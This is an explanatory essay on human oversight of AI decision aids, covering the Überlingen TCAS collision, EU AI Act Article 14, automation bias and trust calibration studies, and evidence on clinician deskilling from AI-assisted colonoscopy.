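The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the aircraft would have moved apart. The Tupolev would probably have passed below the Boeing, as the controller intended, if the Boeing had stayed level. In an accuracy test of TCAS, its instruction to the Tupolev to climb would have counted as correct.

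Germany's accident investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS order. They also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, while many Western airlines taught pilots to put TCAS first. A similar conflict had already injured about 100 people in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb.

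ICAO later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers improved how TCAS reverses its advisories when one aircraft doesn't follow them. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre.

The rule makes sense for TCAS, which has more recent information than the controller and coordinates both aircraft. It wouldn't suit a radiologist, who may know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. Hospitals could still learn from the accident, because two clinicians can make similarly conflicting decisions if one assumes the AI has the final say and the other assumes the doctor does.

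### A legal duty to supervise

In the European Union, human supervision of some AI will soon be a legal requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) says that companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate to the system, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
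- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

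The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias may do little to prevent it. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial described earlier had 20 hours of training on AI, but the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors the supervisor must catch.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies on government use of algorithms, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people using an algorithm's predictions couldn't reliably judge the accuracy of the algorithm or of their own predictions.

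Green thinks that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because a human reviewer makes it seem safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that people contribute nothing. In the screening trials, radiologists found cancers on scans that the software had tagged as normal, and they declined to recall most of the women the software rated most at risk. A supervisor can also be useful without catching every error. If a hospital's new scanner makes its AI flag far too many patients, someone may notice the pattern within days and switch the AI off. To do that, they need authority more than constant vigilance. Dropping the oversight requirement wouldn't make a faulty system safer.

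Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This seems compatible with Article 14, which already requires oversight to be effective. A hospital could test its oversight by putting cases with known AI errors into its readers' ordinary work and counting how many errors they catch. The same standard would bar carmakers from selling a system that depends on drivers taking over until they had shown that ordinary drivers notice its failures and take over in time.

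## Matching trust to reliability

Testing readers with planted errors shows how many they catch, but to raise that number, a hospital has to change when readers trust the AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much and didn't step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can leave a good machine unused, as when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

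Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes a lot when the machine's reliability does. If someone trusts an AI that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Trust can also be more or less specific. A radiologist with specific trust might rely on software to find calcium deposits but not faint masses.

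Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so one can change without the other. A doctor may trust an AI but be too busy to consult it, or doubt it but follow its advice because she trusts her own judgement even less.

### Right on average, wrong case by case

Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 82 of them, and each doctor is right in 70 before seeing its advice.

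| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor A ends up agreeing with the AI | Doctor B ends up agreeing with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All cases | | 100 | 82 | 82 |

Both doctors follow the AI in 82% of cases, which is also how often it is right, so on average their trust appears to match its reliability perfectly. But Doctor A's final answers are right in 76% of cases and Doctor B's in 86%. When Doctor A disagrees with the AI, she does no better than a coin toss, so she would be right more often if she always followed it. Doctor B outperforms the AI because she can usually tell when it is wrong.

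Two measures separate the doctors:

- overreliance = right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong
- underreliance = wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right

Doctor A's overreliance is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, and her underreliance is 12 ÷ 24, also 50%. For Doctor B, the figures are 8% and 29%.

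A simpler measure of overreliance is the share of all wrong advice that a person accepts, which is 67% for Doctor A and 39% for Doctor B. But this measure includes six cases that each doctor had already got wrong, so the AI didn't cause those errors.

Changing only Doctor A's average level of trust can raise her score to at most 82, the AI's own score. If she sided with the AI in a share s of their disagreements, chosen at random, she would be right in 70 + 12s cases, which reaches 82 when she always sides with it. To do better than the AI, she has to recognise some of its errors.

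### Telling people how accurate the AI is

The simplest remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI is, which should correct those who expect far too much or too little of it. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show them which advice is wrong. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people sorting dots knew their aid's accuracy and still did worse than the aid alone.

People may also adjust too little to what they learn about an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

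| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The value of using the AI fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, but the bids fell by only 6 cents, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected a lower success rate than they had seen. This could explain part of the narrow range of bids.

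Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams, being more surprising, to put people off more than failures on hard ones. But the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly.

The stated figure also has to apply to the setting where the AI is used. An AI's score on a standard set of medical questions may be well above or below its accuracy on a particular clinic's patients.

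### Showing confidence in each case

An AI can also show how confident it is in each answer, so that people know which advice to check. This only works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people pay attention to the confidence ratings.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking. They built an AI that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. This worked fairly well, since the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

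Raters recruited online then checked the sentences that were hardest for the AI. Seeing its verdict and confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than raters who had no help. The AI's confidence was 62% or less on all these sentences, and the display would have labelled it "low", so people followed wrong verdicts despite having a reason to doubt them.

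This was one way of showing confidence to people with no special training, and doctors might respond differently. UCSF lists a trial that will show clinicians an AI's predictions with or without a margin of error, using eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Some of the predictions will be deliberately misleading.

### A traffic light for doctors

In their first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues found that wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered the scores of doctors trained in AI. They then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint posted in June. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, also trained in AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without the remedy. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into those for three of the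 cases.

The treated group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to lower their expectations to a realistic level. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three AI models. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the treated group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

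That is a worthwhile gain from something so easy to add, although the true effect could be quite small. We can't tell from the trial whether the accuracy figure, the light or both caused it. A plain reminder to check each recommendation might also have worked.

It also matters whether the physicians became better at spotting wrong advice or just more suspicious of all advice. By the earlier calculation for planted errors, a doctor would do better by ignoring an AI that was wrong half the time, but worse by ignoring one that was rarely wrong. A remedy that works by making doctors more suspicious could therefore succeed in this trial but do harm in a clinic where the AI is rarely wrong.

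Another problem with the traffic light is that the models behind it may share ChatGPT's errors. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. The light was to show red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if all three were 100% confident and orange otherwise.

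Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on those tests is 80% and it gives a wrong answer that it rates as 95% likely to be right. The light would turn red only if the other two models' ratings averaged below 72.5%. If they make the same mistake, the light will be orange or green.

In this trial, researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. As described earlier, language models' errors tend to resemble each other's more than people's, so the light would probably miss more of them.

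Suppose doctors catch 50% of the AI's errors with no light, 80% when the light is red, and 30% when it is any other colour, because a light that isn't red reassures them.

| Share of the AI's errors that turn the light red | Share of errors that doctors catch |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 40% | 50%, the same as with no light |
| 20% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the same light could help with planted errors and be useless or even harmful with real ones. Reserving green for complete certainty is a sensible precaution, since few wrong answers should then get it. Using mistakes that ChatGPT had actually made could also have made the trial a harder test.

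### Explanations and evidence

An explanation should let people check the AI's reasoning and reject it when it is faulty, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the hard sentences.

Raters who saw an AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

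The best display left out the AI's reasoning and verdicts altogether. It showed only search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages.

| | Raters without help | Raters with evidence only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's hidden verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's hidden verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The small increase in the bottom row could be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm. The AI may have found useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Another display showed raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This neither misled nor helped them, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the raters may have ignored it.

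The advantage of showing evidence didn't last. By a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. A display that helps beginners should therefore be tested again on experienced staff.

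Evidence also seems to have helped in a study of court work. An American court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, but it must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

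They built an AI that checks each requirement and links its recommendation to highlighted passages in the case files. Then they randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the AI were right about 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took 26% less time over each one. (The 6.0% improvement in the paper's summary is the same gain expressed as a share of the unaided students' accuracy.)

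| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the AI scored only one to three points higher than the AI alone. This would be synergy, but Worledge and colleagues didn't show that the differences were more than chance. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

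Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. When a defect was serious enough to prevent judgment, students with the AI correctly rejected the case in 9 of 11 reviews, compared with 8 of 11 for students without it. The AI helped more with defects that should have reduced the amount owed. Students with it caught 17 of 18, and students without it caught 11 of 18. The study also counted any requirement a student hadn't reached after ten minutes as satisfied, so students with the AI may have caught some of the extra defects because they finished on time.

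### Deciding before seeing the advice

The AI can also give its advice only after the person has answered. She then has to examine the case herself and can compare her answer with the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. The safety net in the PRAIM screening study used the same order.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people match trust to reliability in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the questions teams answered together, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

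The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, higher than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs. Overreliance was only 1.7% and underreliance 3.9%.

The success can't be attributed entirely to deciding first, because no comparison group saw the AI's answers from the start. The players also often knew when they needed help. On about half the questions, they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time.

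The averages were low, but results were much worse when an AI repeated a team's mistake. If one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other was right, underreliance rose to 64.5%. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%. People understandably treated agreement as confirmation.

When players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was little better than chance at showing who was right. The teams were more likely to trust explanations that contained quotations or used similar words to the question. The AI's understanding of the question and the coherence of its reasoning were better guides to whether it was right.

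Deciding first also takes longer, because the person has to finish her own assessment and then reconsider it. In an emergency, she may not have time for both. She may also become attached to her first answer, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### Learning where the AI fails

Training can give people the specific trust that Lee and See describe. General lessons about AI are probably not enough, judging by Qazi and colleagues' first trial. A doctor needs to know which mistakes her own AI assistant makes, such as overlooking rare drug reactions or misreading a particular kind of scan.

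The quiz players seem to have learned which AIs to trust by watching them. When their two AIs disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Some of that rise may reflect easier choices in later rounds, because each round had its own theme.

The teams were slower to act on what they learned. In another part of the game, an AI could answer without asking its team, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could silence an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by doing this, but that 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have.

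Unlike quiz players, most doctors don't find out within seconds whether an AI was right. Somebody therefore has to collect the AI's known errors and show them to staff, or coach staff at work, as happened in the Kenyan clinics described later. This training goes out of date when the software changes, because a new version may fail on different cases.

### Showing advice only where it helps

An organisation can decide in advance which cases need a person and what that person should see, instead of asking people to judge every piece of advice. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for chest X-rays gave some support to this approach.

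Jain and colleagues let their AI decide alone when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to human raters. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence.

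These gains may be slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences. Some of the raters who saw the evidence had also practised in earlier rounds. In the final round, the arrangement reached 90.3% without anyone seeing the evidence.

For safety, the errors that people never see matter more. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it handled without human review, so even careful raters couldn't correct them. That may be acceptable for fact-checking, but a hospital using the same method would have to know what kinds of patients the AI was confidently wrong about.

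Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the approach on a wider range of questions, including ones about advanced science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The approach raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so giving people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI's confidence didn't identify them. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%, so those questions were mostly hard for both. Routing by confidence worked better in the fact-checking study because people were better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

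Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with the hardest questions. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone. The gain was 17.4 points on questions where the AI's main answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues see this as overreliance, but that is doubtful because, on the measures above, people did no worse than before when the AI was wrong. They did miss some of the available help, however, because they tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

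For another group, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered only those on which its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, lowered it by 42 points on a set of advanced science questions, and made no difference to detecting deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none were about whether anyone was being deceptive. The accuracy figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight sets.

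The deception result is still a useful warning. An AI that selects which parts of a problem a person sees can leave out the part that matters, and the person then has no chance to catch the error.

### What carries over to safety-critical work

Fact-checking, court paperwork and quizzes aren't safety-critical work, although a wrong court judgment can do someone serious harm. The participants were mostly online raters, students and quiz players, and in most of the tasks the AI's errors were far more common than missed cancers are in screening. Readers shouldn't expect gains of exactly the same size in a hospital or cockpit.

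The benefit of cited evidence should carry over to tasks where checking a source is quicker than finding it. A doctor can easily confirm that a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy if the software links to the right line. But a radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide what it is. Citations also do little to prevent omission errors, because the AI can't cite evidence of a hazard it has overlooked.

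The same problem with agreement probably applies in hospitals. A second AI's agreement with a doctor, or with the first AI, is weak evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital would need to count these shared errors, in the way Amoei and colleagues recommend, before displaying agreement as reassurance.

Hospitals could also copy the quiz study's method by recording the doctor's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision. But hazards are so rare that this would take a long time. Suppose a screening programme reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. If a radiologist finds 80 of those alone and the AI independently misses 30% of cancers, it will miss only about 24 of the 80 she found. If she then changed her mind about 6 of those 24, her measured overreliance would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. Planted errors would give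 a more precise answer much sooner, despite the drawbacks described earlier.

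## Gains and losses of skill over time

All these ways of matching trust to reliability depend on what the person can do without the AI, and that can change. Someone who uses an assistant every day may lose some of her skill, or learn from its corrections and improve. An update may also change which mistakes the assistant makes. A gain measured in the first months may therefore not last.

Much of the medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps as she withdraws it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so she removes them. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later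 or die from it.

### From trials to routine use

Early trials of AI in colonoscopy were encouraging. Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, found that AI significantly raised the detection rate without lengthening the inspection. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials with an average increase of 8.1 percentage points.

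The detection rate doesn't show how many adenomas a doctor overlooks. To measure that, researchers can examine each patient twice in a row and count what the first examination missed. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes two trials in which AI significantly reduced this miss rate.

Other randomised trials found less benefit from AI. The Hospitalist reports one, mainly relevant to community practices, in which detection rates were similar with and without AI. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors who already had high detection rates found more adenomas with AI, but most of the extra ones were tiny, and the detection rate didn't rise significantly. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no significant rise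 at expert centres among patients with an inherited risk of bowel cancer.

Results from everyday practice were also disappointing at first. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies and an international trial in everyday practice, neither of which found that AI helped experienced doctors.

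The largest study of routine use had more positive results. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) used records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies to compare 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that didn't.

| Facilities | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change |
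| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| Without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The two changes differ by 4.9 points, a bit more than half the average gain in the earlier trials. Doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and the records don't show when they did, so the gain from using it may have been larger. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, half of the 124 doctors who answered a survey thought the AI gave too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

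The benefit of finding the extra adenomas is less clear. Dominitz and colleagues found no improvement in detection of other lesions, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

A conference abstract covered by HMP Global Learning Network reports fewer cancers in the AI era. Within three years of a colonoscopy, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% before the AI era. But much else may have changed between the two periods. The abstract also reports detection rates of only 0.13% and 0.19% for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. The Polish doctors in the next study found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, so the abstract's database probably missed most of them.

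### The fall in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors' unaided detection during colonoscopy before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

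| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and AI caused it, the centres would have been better off without the AI, because doctors found adenomas less often even when it was on than they had before it arrived. (That second difference was not statistically significant.)

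The low rate with the AI on is also a reason to doubt this explanation. The rate could be low because doctors had become less careful and the AI made up for only half of what they lost, or because the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The patients did change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been at lower risk than those seen first. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60. But they couldn't adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

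The fall was also very uneven. Subtracting the "before" figures from each centre's totals gives these rates:

| Centre | Before AI | After, with the AI off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it less easily explains why they fell at all four. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five female doctors, who did about a quarter of the examinations. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect female doctors more, so chance or differences between patients may have played a part.

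The trial's randomisation doesn't solve these problems, because it makes patients on AI days comparable with patients on other days in the same months, but not with patients from before the centres introduced AI. To find out whether AI caused the fall, researchers would need to compare these centres with similar ones that didn't use AI over the same period.

Even if AI was the cause, three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to find a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found something similar in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. AI help improved their results on tasks such as maths and reading, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Those tasks are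 very different from colonoscopy, but the experiments show that AI can quickly cause such an effect.

### Replies and later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be moving their attention instead of losing skill. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

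*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, found no decline. The study followed doctors at one hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

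*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. (It also says that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 were very experienced.)

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. Distraction is a possible explanation, but invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so more of the seriously ill ones may have been examined without AI.

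The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
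| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%. They also hadn't benefited from the AI, so they had less reason to depend on it.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. If so, it would mainly be a problem for clinics that use AI for only some examinations.

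Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that doctors would learn from the AI and keep the gain. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate did stay above its starting point, but mainly because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations after the AI's removal. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, almost no gain remained. One possible reason is that the software often marks a polyp before the doctor has had time to find it, so she can't tell whether she would have missed it. An alert that appears only after she has made her own decision gives clearer feedback. (The Kenyan clinics in the next section also offer some evidence on learning from alerts.)

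Trainees who have always had AI may never learn to find polyps without it. Jason Dominitz asked in GI & Hepatology News whether they will learn to look for the AI's green boxes instead of polyps. None of these studies can answer that, because even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

### How much a loss of skill matters

The effect of faded skill on safety depends on how often the doctor has to work without the AI's help. Suppose she misses 25% of adenomas on her own and the AI independently misses 20%. She also dismisses 5% of the adenomas it correctly marks. By the earlier formula for the system's miss rate, together they miss:

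20% × 25% + 80% × 5% = 9%

Now suppose that years of using AI raise her own miss rate to 35%, but she responds to its marks as before.

| Situation | Adenomas missed, skill intact | Adenomas missed, skill faded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI always on | 9% | 11% |
| AI off for 10% of examinations | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| AI off for half of examinations | 17% | 23% |
| AI off for all examinations | 25% | 35% |
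| Adenomas that the AI doesn't mark | 25% | 35% |

With the AI always on, her loss of skill raises the miss rate by only 2 percentage points, because the AI catches most of the adenomas she now overlooks. Even if the AI were off for up to 58% of examinations, she would miss fewer adenomas overall than she originally did alone. But she would do much worse than before during a software failure or after moving to a hospital without AI.

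The last row applies even when the AI is working normally. If the AI tends to miss one type of lesion, the harm from faded skill will be concentrated there. Sessile serrated lesions, a flat kind of polyp that can also lead to cancer, may be an example. AI didn't improve their detection in the veterans' study, and Budzyń and colleagues didn't count them. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn about the same lesions.

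Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. But practising on real patients can lead to extra misses. In the example, switching the AI off for 10% of examinations gives a miss rate of 10.6% if this fully preserves the doctor's skill, barely better than the 11% from leaving the AI on and letting her skill fade. Switching it off for more than 12.5% of examinations would cause more misses than it prevents. The researchers also suggest practising in simulations, which avoids this problem.

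The example assumes that the AI's help is large and the loss of skill modest. The Polish figures, taken at face value, imply the reverse. The veterans' study is more reassuring because its detection rate covers every colonoscopy at the facilities with AI, including those in which doctors left it off. The 4.9-point gain therefore accounts for any loss of skill during the study, though it wouldn't account for a slower loss over many years.

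### When the software changes

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make its users worse off if they have learned where the old version fails, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and all 200 of its errors involve flat polyps. A doctor who has noticed this follows its advice on everything else and judges flat polyps herself, getting 150 of the 200 right. An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. It now gets 160 of the flat polyps right, but makes 60 new errors on cases where it used to be reliable. If the doctor doesn't change her habits:

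| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right on flat polyps (of 200) | 0 | 160 |
| AI right on other cases (of 800) | 800 | 740 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of doctor with AI | 95% | 89% |

The doctor gains nothing from the improvement on flat polyps, because she still ignores the AI's advice on them. She also accepts all 60 new errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

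compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Here it is 740 ÷ 800, or 92.5%. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary training methods don't produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to retrain the model with an extra penalty for errors the old version didn't make, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In the example, an update that fixed 60 of the old errors and added no new ones would be right only 86% of the time, but the doctor and AI together would stay at 95%.

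Giving up accuracy for compatibility isn't always worthwhile. The doctor might notice the new errors within weeks, and the more accurate version would then be better for years. But when errors are rare or feedback is slow, as in breast screening, she may never notice them.

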